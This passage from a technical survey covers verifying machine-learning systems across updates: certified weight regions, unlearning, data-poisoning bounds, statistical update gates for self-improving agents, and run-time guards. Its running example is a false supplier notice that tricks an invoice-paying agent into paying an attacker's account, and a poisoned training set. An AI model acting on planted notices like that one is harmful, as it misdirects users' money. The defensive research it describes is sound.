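The hardness result comes from the intersection, because an algorithm that always finds a point in it can also determine whether two such sets overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that determining this is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides). They argue that even linear models with a limit on each error produce polytopes, and that neural networks produce more complicated sets.

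The linear example seems overstated. If the algorithm has kept the inequalities that define the earlier sets, finding a point that satisfies them all is a linear program, which known algorithms solve efficiently. The difficulty must then depend on how the algorithm stores the sets. The argument is more plausible for neural networks, whose sets have no such simple description.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that works for the limited range of tasks a company has, or one that tolerates a small loss on old tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that methods which store or recreate old examples are the most promising, because they approximate perfect memory.

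### How much memory several tasks need

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measure the requirement in bits. Their learner sees *k* tasks in order and may draw as many examples as it likes from the current one. At the end, its error on every task must be at most ε. They assume that a single rule fits all the tasks, so the tasks never conflict. Even then, for some classes of rules, a learner that sees each task once needs at least on the order of:

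*kdb*/ε bits

Here *d* measures how rich the class of rules is, and *b* is the number of bits in one example. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so using one system for all of them saves no memory over using a separate system for each.

The tasks in the proof can be pictured as lists of account numbers. Each early task shows one supplier's genuine numbers. The last task shows a long list of false numbers for just one of those suppliers, and the learner must then tell that supplier's genuine numbers from the false ones. The early tasks don't indicate which supplier this will be, so the learner must either store some information about every supplier's genuine numbers or store the long list of false ones at the end. Chen and colleagues choose the sizes so that both options require a lot of memory.

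The bound applies to classes constructed for the proof, and other problems may have more shared structure. It also depends on seeing each task only once. With *c* passes through the whole sequence, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm whose memory grows roughly as:

(*k*/ε)<sup>2/*c*</sup> *db*

If there are 100 tasks and ε is 0.01, the factor in front of *db* is 10,000 for the one-pass bound. It falls to about 100 with four passes and 10 with eight, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Replaying old examples is a way to make extra passes, but the developer has to keep those examples or be able to collect them again.

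### When only the entries change

Many agents learn only by writing entries, while their weights stay fixed. This removes some of the obstacles and changes others.

| Obstacle | Learning in the weights | Learning in entries |
|---|---|---|
| The verified network changes | At every update | Only when the developer switches models |
| Earlier data are missing | Often | Only if deletion or consolidation removed them |
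| New data differ from old, partly because of the agent's actions | Yes | Yes |
| Checks take longer than the time between changes | Likely for large networks | Not for proofs about the code, but tests of the whole agent can fall behind |
| The specification has to change | Yes | Less often, if it refers to the current entries |
| New learning damages old abilities | Yes | Not through the weights, but a bad merge can lose an entry |

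The memory bound is also less of a problem for entries. The bound covers all the bits a learner keeps, inside or outside the network, and a company can add disk space more easily than it can enlarge a trained model. The agent still has to retrieve the right entry, which the bound doesn't address.

The payment rule names no particular account, so it is an example of a specification that can still apply when new information arrives. If Harlow really moves to a new bank, the user approves the new account number without changing the rule.

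A proof about a fixed network may not cover its later inputs, because new entries in the store change them. Suppose the payment neuron has its original weights, and the software calculates the payee's familiarity *v* from past payments in the store. After several payments to 4471, *v* rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A payment with *u* at 0.5 now scores 0.3, and the software lets it through. The proof covered values of *v* only up to 0.3. The analyst can't extend it to every possible *v*, because the condition is false for large values. The designer could instead count only payments that the user confirmed, so that the agent's mistakes can't make an attacker's account look familiar.

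## Certifying changes to the weights before they are made

A proof about a network covers only one setting of the weights, so it no longer applies after the next update. A developer can instead prove in advance that the specification holds for every setting in a region of weights. An update that stays inside this region needs no new proof, whatever data the developer trained on.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. A program computes a certified region around the current weights. The developer then trains on new data as usual, and whenever a step takes the weights out of the region, the program moves them back to the nearest point inside it. This projection takes very little time, so the method would suit a company that updates its model every few hours. It might also satisfy regulators, because the US Food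 and Drug Administration has outlined guidelines that allow pre-planned updates to medical models if the maker can show in advance that they are safe.

### A region for three weights

Suppose a small network scores payments by how unusual they are, on a scale *x* from 0 to 1:

*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>2</sub> max(0, *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*) + *b*

The software stops a payment if its score is positive. With *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2, *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *b* = −1, the most unusual payments (*x* = 1) score 1, so the software stops them. The specification is that *f*(1) must stay positive.

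Now let each weight move by up to *a*, where *a* is less than 1. The score is lowest when all three weights are at the bottom of their ranges:

(1 − *a*)(2 − *a*) − 1 − *a* = 1 − 4*a* + *a*<sup>2</sup>

If *a* is 0.25, the lowest score is 0.0625, so every combination of weights in the region meets the specification. If *a* is 0.3, the lowest score is −0.11, and the region contains weights that would let the payment through. The largest safe value of *a* is just under 0.268.

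With *a* at 0.25, *w*<sub>1</sub> may lie anywhere between 1.75 and 2.25. If new training lowers *w*<sub>1</sub> to 1.5 and leaves the other weights unchanged, the program clips it to 1.75. The unclipped update would have been harmless, because *f*(1) would still have been 0.5. But each weight can move independently within the region, and 1.5 would fail if *w*<sub>2</sub> were 0.75 and *b* were −1.25.

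The rule for multiplying ranges also affects which regions the program accepts. The calculation above compares the ends of the ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a rule that uses the centre and radius of each range, and for this network it gives a lower limit of 1 − 4*a* − *a*<sup>2</sup>. At *a* = 0.25 the limit is −0.0625, so the program would reject a safe region. It would accept values of *a* up to about 0.236. A loose rule like this never certifies an unsafe region, but it restricts learning to smaller regions.

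### Searching for a large region

The general definition uses a penalty φ(θ, *x*, *y*) for a network with weights θ on an input *x* whose right answer is *y*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. A connected region *T* that contains the current weights is certified if:

for every θ′ in *T*, E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over all cases of the old task, and δ is the highest error rate the developer will accept. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call *T* a locally invariant domain. They call an update procedure δ-safe if the average stays at or below δ whatever new data the procedure receives, so any procedure that always ends inside *T* is δ-safe.

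A region that contains only the current weights also meets the definition, but it rules out all learning. The program therefore looks for the largest region it can certify on *N* sample cases:

maximise |*T*| subject to max<sub>θ′∈*T*</sub> (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> φ(θ′, *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ δ

No program can search through regions of every shape, so in practice *T* is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Applying the interval rule to ranges of weights instead of inputs gives an upper bound on the error rate anywhere in the box.

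The program then adjusts the limits in small steps to increase:

|*T*| + λ(δ − bound)

The factor λ sets how heavily the search penalizes errors. It rises while the bound exceeds δ and falls when the bound is below δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so during the search the program instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Afterwards it recomputes the bound with the actual accuracy. A mistake in the search can therefore produce a poor region, but if the region were invalid, this final calculation would show it.

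A smaller region can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the regions that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search. Later regions were larger, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search had mostly widened the ranges of weights that have little effect on the output. They therefore save several regions during the search. When new training begins, the program can project the weights onto whichever saved region is closest or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

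### From a sample to all cases

The definition concerns all cases of the old task, but the program sees only *N* of them. For penalties between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as for any test on separate data. With probability at least 1 − β:

true error ≤ bound on the sample + √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

With β at 0.05, the margin is again 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases, but 8.7 points for 200. A company that accepts an error rate of 10 per cent and has 10,000 cases therefore needs a bound on the sample of at most 8.8 per cent.

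One margin covers every point in the region at once, because the interval calculation assigns each sample case its worst outcome anywhere in the region, and the inequality applies to the average of these worst-case outcomes.

The argument requires that the sample had no influence on the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a separate evaluation set, but their pseudocode uses the same data to train the network and compute the region. A developer could fix this by keeping a fresh sample for the final check. If that check covers several saved regions, the permitted failure probability β has to be divided among them. With 10,000 cases, checking 100 regions instead of one raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

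### Several tasks in a row

After each task, the program computes a region for that task and keeps only the part that lies in all the earlier regions. This is easy for boxes, because the program only needs to take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each weight.

Suppose new data show that moderately unusual payments, with *x* = 0.5, are harmless, so *f*(0.5) should be negative. The original weights give 0. Training inside the first region might move the weights to *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1.8, *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *b* = −1.2, which gives *f*(0.5) = −0.3. If each weight may then move by up to 0.1, *f*(0.5) is at most −0.055.

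| Weight | Region for the first task | Region for the second task | Part in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub> | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 1.75 to 1.9 |
| *w*<sub>2</sub> | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| *b* | −1.25 to −0.75 | −1.3 to −1.1 | −1.25 to −1.1 |

The intersection of the two regions has less than 4 per cent of the first region's volume. Suppose a third task requires the most unusual payments to score above 1.2, so that the software can also alert a manager. The highest score they can get with weights in the intersection is 1.1 × 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.99, so the network can't learn this task. The weights (4, 1, −2.5) would satisfy all three requirements, but the network can't use them because they lie outside the first region and the intersection can only shrink.

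The guarantee also covers only tasks the network has already learned. New data can be arbitrary or even hostile, so nobody can promise in advance that the network will learn from them. If the network fails to reach the required accuracy on a new task, that task has no certified region, because a certified region must contain the current weights.

A developer who has kept old examples can avoid some of the shrinkage by using data from all the tasks to compute a new region around the current weights. This region doesn't have to lie inside the old ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this with 1,000 to 15,000 stored examples, and it improved accuracy considerably in the harder settings. But their program draws only 200 examples per task for each calculation, which would require the margin of 8.7 points. A company that has had to delete the old data also can't use this method.

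### Nested boxes in InterContiNet

An earlier method, InterContiNet, puts each new box inside the previous one from the start. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, write each weight as:

*w* = *w*\* + tanh(μ) *r*\*

Here *w*\* and *r*\* are the centre and radius of the weight's old range. Training may change μ freely, but tanh(μ) always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave its old range. After training, the program gives each weight the widest new range that fits inside its old one, then shrinks the new ranges until the accuracy it can prove reaches a chosen fraction of the accuracy it measures.

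In one experiment, the network classified 95.3 per cent of the first task's images correctly. With the fraction set to 95 per cent, its accuracy on them could never fall below about 90.5 per cent. With the fraction set to 5 per cent, the guaranteed accuracy was below 5 per cent, but the measured accuracy stayed above 90 per cent throughout. The guarantees apply to the training images and include no correction for new ones.

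Wołczyk and colleagues present the boxes as a way to reduce an NP-hard problem to one solvable in polynomial time. The boxes make intersections easy to calculate, but the method can miss solutions such as (4, 1, −2.5). It therefore solves an easier problem than the one Knoblauch and colleagues studied, which was to find suitable weights wherever they lie.

### Accuracy on images and text

Researchers often test continual learning on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by training a network on two digits at a time. In the easiest setting, the network is given the pair that each image comes from. In a harder setting, it isn't given the pair, but it only has to choose between two answers, such as odd and even. In the hardest, it has to identify which of the ten digits each image shows.

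The table shows Wołczyk and colleagues' results after five tasks, for a network with about 480,000 weights. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) and LwF (learning without forgetting) come without guarantees. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF trains the updated network to match the old network's outputs on the new data.

| Method | Pair known | Two answers | Ten digits |
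|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all digits together | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet does about as well as the methods without guarantees, but in the hardest setting they all do far worse than a network trained on all the data at once. In that setting, InterContiNet reached 19.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against 82.7 per cent for the jointly trained network. It also can't handle batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, because batch normalisation rescales neurons using running averages that later data may change.

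Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network for MNIST, with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. They report accuracy close to that of the other methods, with a certified minimum. In their comparison, InterContiNet's regions tended to collapse, which they attribute to numerical instability. They note that InterContiNet's original settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10<sup>−20</sup>.

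Their regions also restricted new learning. In the ten-digit setting, a network confined to an ordinary region classified only 20 per cent of the second task's images correctly. Accuracy rose to 39 per cent when they fixed the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most for the first task and searched for a region in the rest. It reached 73 per cent when they used data from the second task in advance and fixed the 82.5 per cent of weights that mattered least for that task. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of at least 15 percentage points. A company may have such data in advance if it plans to add a language, but not if it needs to detect a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

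For CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network was trained on the first task, and afterwards only its final classifier could change. When the network had to choose between two answers, its measured accuracy was higher than that of the other methods, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved without a certificate.

The tests on text had the same structure. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of text embeddings from five existing models, including one from OpenAI. In one test, they trained the layer to detect hate speech in one collection of comments, certified a region, and updated the layer on five other collections. In another, they trained it to distinguish positive from negative reviews in English, then updated it on reviews in other languages. The certificates guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its accuracy on the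 original task. Accuracy on the new tasks was sometimes slightly lower than with EWC and sometimes as good or better.

These results are weak evidence about updating a whole language model. A linear layer with two outputs and embeddings of 3,072 numbers has only about 6,000 weights, and with a single layer the bounds can't loosen from layer to layer. Width is a problem even in one layer. If an embedding has length 1 and its 3,072 numbers are all the same size, moving every weight by 0.01 can shift a score by 0.55. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that their method applies in principle to models of any size, but they warn that in deep networks the ranges for the early layers may become so narrow that those layers can hardly learn.

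The running time is moderate for small networks. Learning two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

### Repairing a certificate after training

In 2024, Pham and Sun instead let training break a certificate, after which the program tries to restore it. Their certificate lists a range for every neuron. Whenever a layer's inputs lie in their ranges, its outputs must too. A checker can confirm this one layer at a time.

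During retraining, the program adds a few examples from the input ranges in the specification, labelled with the old network's answers. It also penalises neurons that leave their ranges. If the certificate fails after training and a new verification doesn't succeed either, the program adjusts individual neurons. Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to between *m* and *M*, and its output must lie between *l* and *u*. Its bias *b* then has to satisfy:

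*l* − *m* ≤ *b* ≤ *u* − *M*

If the inputs contribute between 1.0 and 1.4 and the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, the bias can be anything from −0.5 to −0.3, and the program picks −0.4. If the inputs' contribution varies by more than the width of the permitted range, no bias works. This happened for all five outputs of one ACAS Xu network. Pham and Sun raised the upper limit for one output from 2.39 to 4.77 and lowered the lower limit for another from −3.35 to −6.70. The specification still followed from the wider ranges, and Pham and Sun could then repair the network. Its accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent.

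Only one of the 45 networks in the main experiments needed such a repair. Adding the examples was enough to preserve nearly all the verified properties, although the program still had to check them after training. When a repair fails, the program drops the certificate, so a developer can't guarantee before an update that the property will still hold afterward.

Pham and Sun also retrained one network four times, adding a new pair of digits each time. The network had 25 certificates, each guaranteeing that small changes to a particular image of a 0 or 1 would not alter its answer. All 25 still held after the retraining, but the network's overall accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent. It still recognised 64 per cent of the 0s and 78 per cent of the 1s, and over 95 per cent of the newly learned 8s and 9s. It recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, which no certificate covered. When Pham and Sun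 kept a fifth of the old training data, the final accuracy was 89.5 per cent.

### Regions for a program that acts

A program that learns from rewards poses a further problem, because its actions determine which situations it meets. After an update it may reach situations that never occurred when the developer tested it, so a sample from the old behaviour can miss them. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, solve this for small environments by listing every dangerous situation in advance. They assume a function *U*, where *U*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if action *a* in situation *s* has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. Their specification is:

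in every situation with at least one unsafe action, the action with the highest probability is safe

The developer doesn't need a complete model of the environment for this. In Frozen Lake, a game in which a program crosses a grid with holes in the ice, a simple rule marks every move that could end in a hole. The guarantee then covers the whole list, so it needs no margin for sampling error.

To find a region, SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions as a smooth substitute for the specification. If a situation has *M* safe actions, this total must exceed *M*/(*M* + 1), which guarantees that the most probable action is safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, for example, a total above 0.75 means that at least one safe action has a probability above 0.25 and the unsafe one has a probability below 0.25. A lower total doesn't guarantee this. If two safe actions have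 probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23, their total is 0.61, but an unsafe action with a probability of 0.39 is still the most probable, so the program chooses it.

SafeAdapt then trains the program on a new task and clips every weight to its certified range after each step. The table shows averages over ten runs of Frozen Lake, where the new task has holes in different places. The larger grid uses a different arrangement of holes from the smaller one.

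| Grid and training method | Dangerous situations of the old task handled safely | Old-task games without a fall | Reward on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

SafeAdapt's guarantee did not reduce performance on the new task on the smaller grid, but on the larger one SafeAdapt sometimes failed to learn the task. In Poisoned Apple, where the program collects good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and has to avoid bad ones, all three methods avoided the bad apples when they played the old task again. However, unrestricted training and EWC would have chosen an unsafe move in 7 per cent of the dangerous situations, which those games did not reach. SafeAdapt would have chosen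 a safe move in all of them. Its reward on the old task still fell from 1.96 to 0.91, because the specification forbids bad apples but doesn't require the program to find good ones.

The networks that chose the moves had only about 5,600 weights for the 4 × 4 grid and 73,000 for Poisoned Apple. The theorem also assumes that the program always takes its most probable action. A program that met the threshold of 0.75 but picked its actions partly at random, as language models pick words, could still choose an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time.

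The list is the main obstacle for an agent that pays invoices. Its situation includes all the text it has read, and nobody could list every text that might lead it to pay 4471. A developer could apply the method to a small component that sees only a few facts, such as whether the user has approved the payee and which of five bands the amount falls into. That component would have ten situations, and someone could label them all. The proof would then depend on the software that establishes those facts.

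### Removing one example from the weights

A user may ask a company to delete a record that has already influenced a model's weights. Deleting it from the store leaves those weights unchanged. The company could train the model again without the record, but this is expensive. Certified unlearning is a cheaper procedure with a proof that its result is almost indistinguishable from retraining. For every set *S* of possible weights, it requires:

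Pr[unlearn(train(*D*), *z*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[train(*D* without *z*) ∈ *S*] + η

It also requires the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Here *D* is the training data, *z* is the record, and η is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and η is 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. Chuan Guo and colleagues published a definition of this kind in 2020.

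One way to meet it is to prove that the faster procedure produces weights close to those from retraining, then hide the remaining difference with random noise. Suppose a model has one weight, and the two procedures give values at most 0.001 apart. The developer adds noise to both values from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e<sup>−|*w*|/*s*</sup>. Moving the centre of the distribution by 0.001 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e<sup>0.001/*s*</sup>, so setting *s* to 0.01 achieves ε = 0.1. If the developer could only prove that the values are within 0.1 of each other, the same ε would require a hundred times as much noise, which could ruin the model.

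Good limits on this distance exist for linear classifiers with a suitable penalty on large weights, because their loss has a single lowest point that moves only slightly when one example is removed. But training a deep network can end at very different weights after a small change, so Guo and colleagues removed examples from linear classifiers, some of them on top of a fixed network. Later methods for neural networks add noise during further training or make assumptions about how quickly the gradient changes, and researchers have tested them mostly on small image classifiers. These methods are far from providing a practical certificate for a large language model.

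The definition also covers only the record that the user names. If the company trained on the false notice about Harlow, a summary of the notice, and the record of the resulting payment, unlearning the notice leaves the influence of the other two in place. The company would need provenance records to find those two.

### Limiting the effect of poisoned training data

A developer can also prove a limit on what an attacker could achieve by changing part of the training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating, for each training step, a range that contains all the weights an attack of a permitted size could produce.

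Suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, and the attacker controls at most one of them. The software limits every gradient to between −1 and 1, so the attacker can shift the average by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, this moves a weight by at most 0.002. The moved weights also change the gradients of the honest examples. If a shift of *r* in the weights changes those gradients by at most *r*, the largest possible shift grows as:

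*r*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1.1*r*<sub>t</sub> + 0.002

The shift starts at 0 and is at most 0.242 after 27 steps and 0.268 after 28. If training without the attack would end at the payment network's original weights, (2, 1, −1), then after 27 steps the poisoned weights must still lie in the region with *a* = 0.25, so the software would stop the most unusual payments whatever the attacker had written. After 28 steps the proof fails, and after 50 the limit on the shift is 2.3, larger than any of the weights.

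Real certificates use more careful calculations, but they also tend to weaken as training goes on. Like the vote over retrieved entries in SMSR, they need a limit on the number of poisoned examples. That limit is hard to justify for an agent that trains on its own records, because one false notice can lead to many payments, each of which becomes a training example.

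## Approving each update and guarding actions at run time

So far, certified regions have only worked for small networks and for the last layers of larger ones. A company that keeps training a large model can still test each new version before installing it, and can have separate software check every action the model requests. The tests give statistical evidence about one version, while the software check can come with a proof, but only for the actions it covers.

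### Freezing a candidate version

An update gate is a procedure that decides whether a new version may replace the current one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe one with these steps:

1. The developer proposes changes and screens them on development data.
2. The developer selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the score and the test method.
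3. The gate reserves part of a fixed error budget for this attempt before anyone sees a result.
4. Both versions run on the same fresh cases. The gate installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough and its fingerprint matches that of the tested version. Otherwise the current version stays.
5. The gate records the attempt and the budget it used, even if the attempt failed.

If training continued during the tests, the company would install a version that nobody had tested. The reserved budget stops a developer from retrying until a bad candidate passes by chance. For a small component, the gate can also rerun a verifier. Wu and colleagues put the test data, the scoring program and the budget record in a protected layer that no candidate can change. This layer is part of the trusted base.

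The company keeps the old version in case it needs a rollback, which means returning to that version. Restoring the old weights is easy, but it doesn't recover money that the new version has paid out. Any entries the new version wrote also remain in the store, and the old version will read them, so the store needs to record which version wrote each entry.

### From proofs to benchmark tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter gate in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that contains axioms about its hardware, initial code and goal. The program can rewrite parts of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now is better than continuing with the current program, which might find a better change later.

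Such a proof is only as reliable as its axioms. If they implied that every notice on a supplier's website is true, the program might prove that it should stop asking users to confirm new account numbers.

Nobody knows how to obtain these proofs for a modern agent, because it is difficult to find an accurate model of a complex learning system and then a proof about it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example that adding a tool for running software tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Wu and colleagues add that randomness isn't the obstacle, since the axioms can include probabilities.

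The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, an agent from the archive examines its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. Its language model's weights stay fixed. Each new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, agents that solve over 40 per cent and rank in the top two attempt another 140.

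After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the SWE-bench gain can't be due to chance alone, although picking the best of many agents exaggerates it somewhat. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

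The archive accepts any agent that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This helped the search, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents and a strict gate would have rejected them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the results were worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent's whole line of descendants.

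A company can use such an archive to find new versions of an agent, but it needs a stricter check before letting one make payments. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes which raise a benchmark score may introduce weaknesses the benchmark doesn't measure. They ran all their agents in sandboxes and found no harmful behaviour.

### How many tests an update needs

If a version fails on a share *p* of cases, it passes *n* independent tests with probability:

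(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A version that fails about 0.3 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. This is why that many tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate.

The risk grows with repeated updates. Suppose the company tests one candidate a week for a year, and every candidate fails just over 0.3 per cent of the time. If the weekly results are independent, the chance of approving at least one of these candidates is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 93 per cent.

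To keep the risk for the whole year at 5 per cent, the company can allow each update a risk of 0.05/52, or about 0.1 per cent. The number of tests is then:

*n* = ln(0.05/52) / ln(0.997) ≈ 2,300

| Updates in a year | Tests for each update | Tests in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 52 (weekly) | 2,300 | 120,000 |
| 1,752 (every five hours, as at Cursor) | 3,500 | 6.1 million |

The correction works even if the results for different weeks depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But within each week, the test cases must still be independent, so ten rewordings of one invoice request don't count as ten tests. The cases must also be new to the candidate and typical of the traffic it will receive.

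Requiring a perfect score also rejects good updates. A version that fails once in 1,000 cases fails only a third as often as the company allows, but it has just a 10 per cent chance of passing all 2,300 tests. The company could allow a few failures, but it would then need more tests.

Random tests are also unlikely to include an attack. If one request in 10,000 involves a false notice like the one about Harlow, 1,000 random cases have a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

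### Gates for a long series of updates

A company may not know how many updates it will make. Wu and colleagues show that it can still limit the total risk to δ by giving attempt *k* the share:

α<sub>k</sub> = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are. With δ at 5 per cent and a failure limit of 0.3 per cent, the first update needs about 1,200 tests, the 52nd needs about 3,600 and the 520th needs about 5,200.

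Wu and colleagues use the budget to limit a different error: accepting an update that doesn't improve the score. They tested this on software that chooses settings for a numerical calculation, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that compared the versions on only eight cases accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The full procedure never did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 per cent risk for every update, with no overall budget, also made no errors and used fewer comparisons than the full procedure. The experiment therefore supports careful testing but doesn't show that the overall budget helps.

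In a more realistic test, the gate was applied to two updates to an image classifier. It accepted the first, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. The second scored 0.4 points higher on the development data but was no better in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the gate rejected it. Each confirmation took about half a minute, whereas the training took hours.

Strict gates can also stop nearly all learning. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared five gates for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows. Two used versions of Wu and colleagues' method. With only 200 validation examples per task set, one of these two accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all its runs.

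Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. When a simple gate accepted every candidate with a higher validation score, 45.6 per cent of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate test data, compared with 2.8 per cent for TRUST. Final performance differed less, rising by an average of 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simple gate.

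The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under the experiment's settings, it allows an expected 30 per cent of accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more, and it doesn't count smaller losses as errors. It also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation cases, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine that limit from data.

If each update is allowed to be one point worse than the last, twenty updates can lower performance by twenty points. Researchers call this bio-creep. In simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly when the approval policy didn't control errors across the whole series of updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that policies that control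 these errors assume independent data from the same source throughout. An agent whose users and suppliers change doesn't meet that condition.

### Checking a skill before storing it

Some agents also learn by storing a library of skills, which are instructions or programs they can reuse in later tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that the main obstacle to letting agents write their own skills is checking each one before it enters the library. It suggests formal methods for skills written as code and behavioural tests for those written in ordinary language.

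Many current checks are weak. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the PSN system undoes a change to its skills if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20 per cent. A change that makes a previously reliable skill fail one time in five would still pass three independent tasks 51 per cent of the time. The survey adds that a skill can stop working when the tools around it change, so the library has to repeat its checks. *Skill-V* (2026) gives each skill a versioned contract and revises it when results in the environment contradict it, which catches an error only after a task has exposed it.

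*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes storing a proof with each skill. The skill declares which capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. One program examines the skill's scripts and computes every kind of effect they could have. Another program rejects any tool call outside the declared list. A model checker then searches short sequences of calls for violations. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11<sup>8</sup>, or about 214 million, sequences. The agent's software rechecks the evidence at start-up, so it doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the skill.

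Metere treats the language model as an adversary and assumes that the software can intercept every tool call the model makes. The property covers the kind of action but not its details, so a skill with permission to make payments could pay 4471 without violating it.

The agent in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) writes security software in SPARK. After each project, it updates a file of advice on how to write and prove SPARK code. Nobody verifies the advice, but a prover checks the code that the agent writes with it. Bad advice can slow the agent down, but it can't make the prover accept code that violates its contracts.

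### Guards that can overrule the learner

The same principle works for actions. In the Simplex architecture, engineers combine a powerful controller they can't verify with a simple backup they can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the other parts, a monitor that detects danger and a decision program that selects which controller to use. If the unverified controller is a learned one, it can change in any way without invalidating the proof, which covers only the monitor, the decision program and the backup.

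Suppose a learned controller drives a rover at up to 2 metres per second, and the backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The rover needs *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a* = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the rover can travel another metre between checks, so the backup must take over whenever an obstacle is less than 3 metres away. The invariant is that the rover always has enough room to stop.

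This proof depends on the model of the brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the rover needs 4 metres to stop and can hit the obstacle even though every program works as specified.

In the traditional design, the backup keeps control once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrain the learned controller while the system runs and later return control to it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use checks at run time instead of verifying the backup in advance. They prove that groups of simulated F-16 aircraft avoid collisions even when their neural controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

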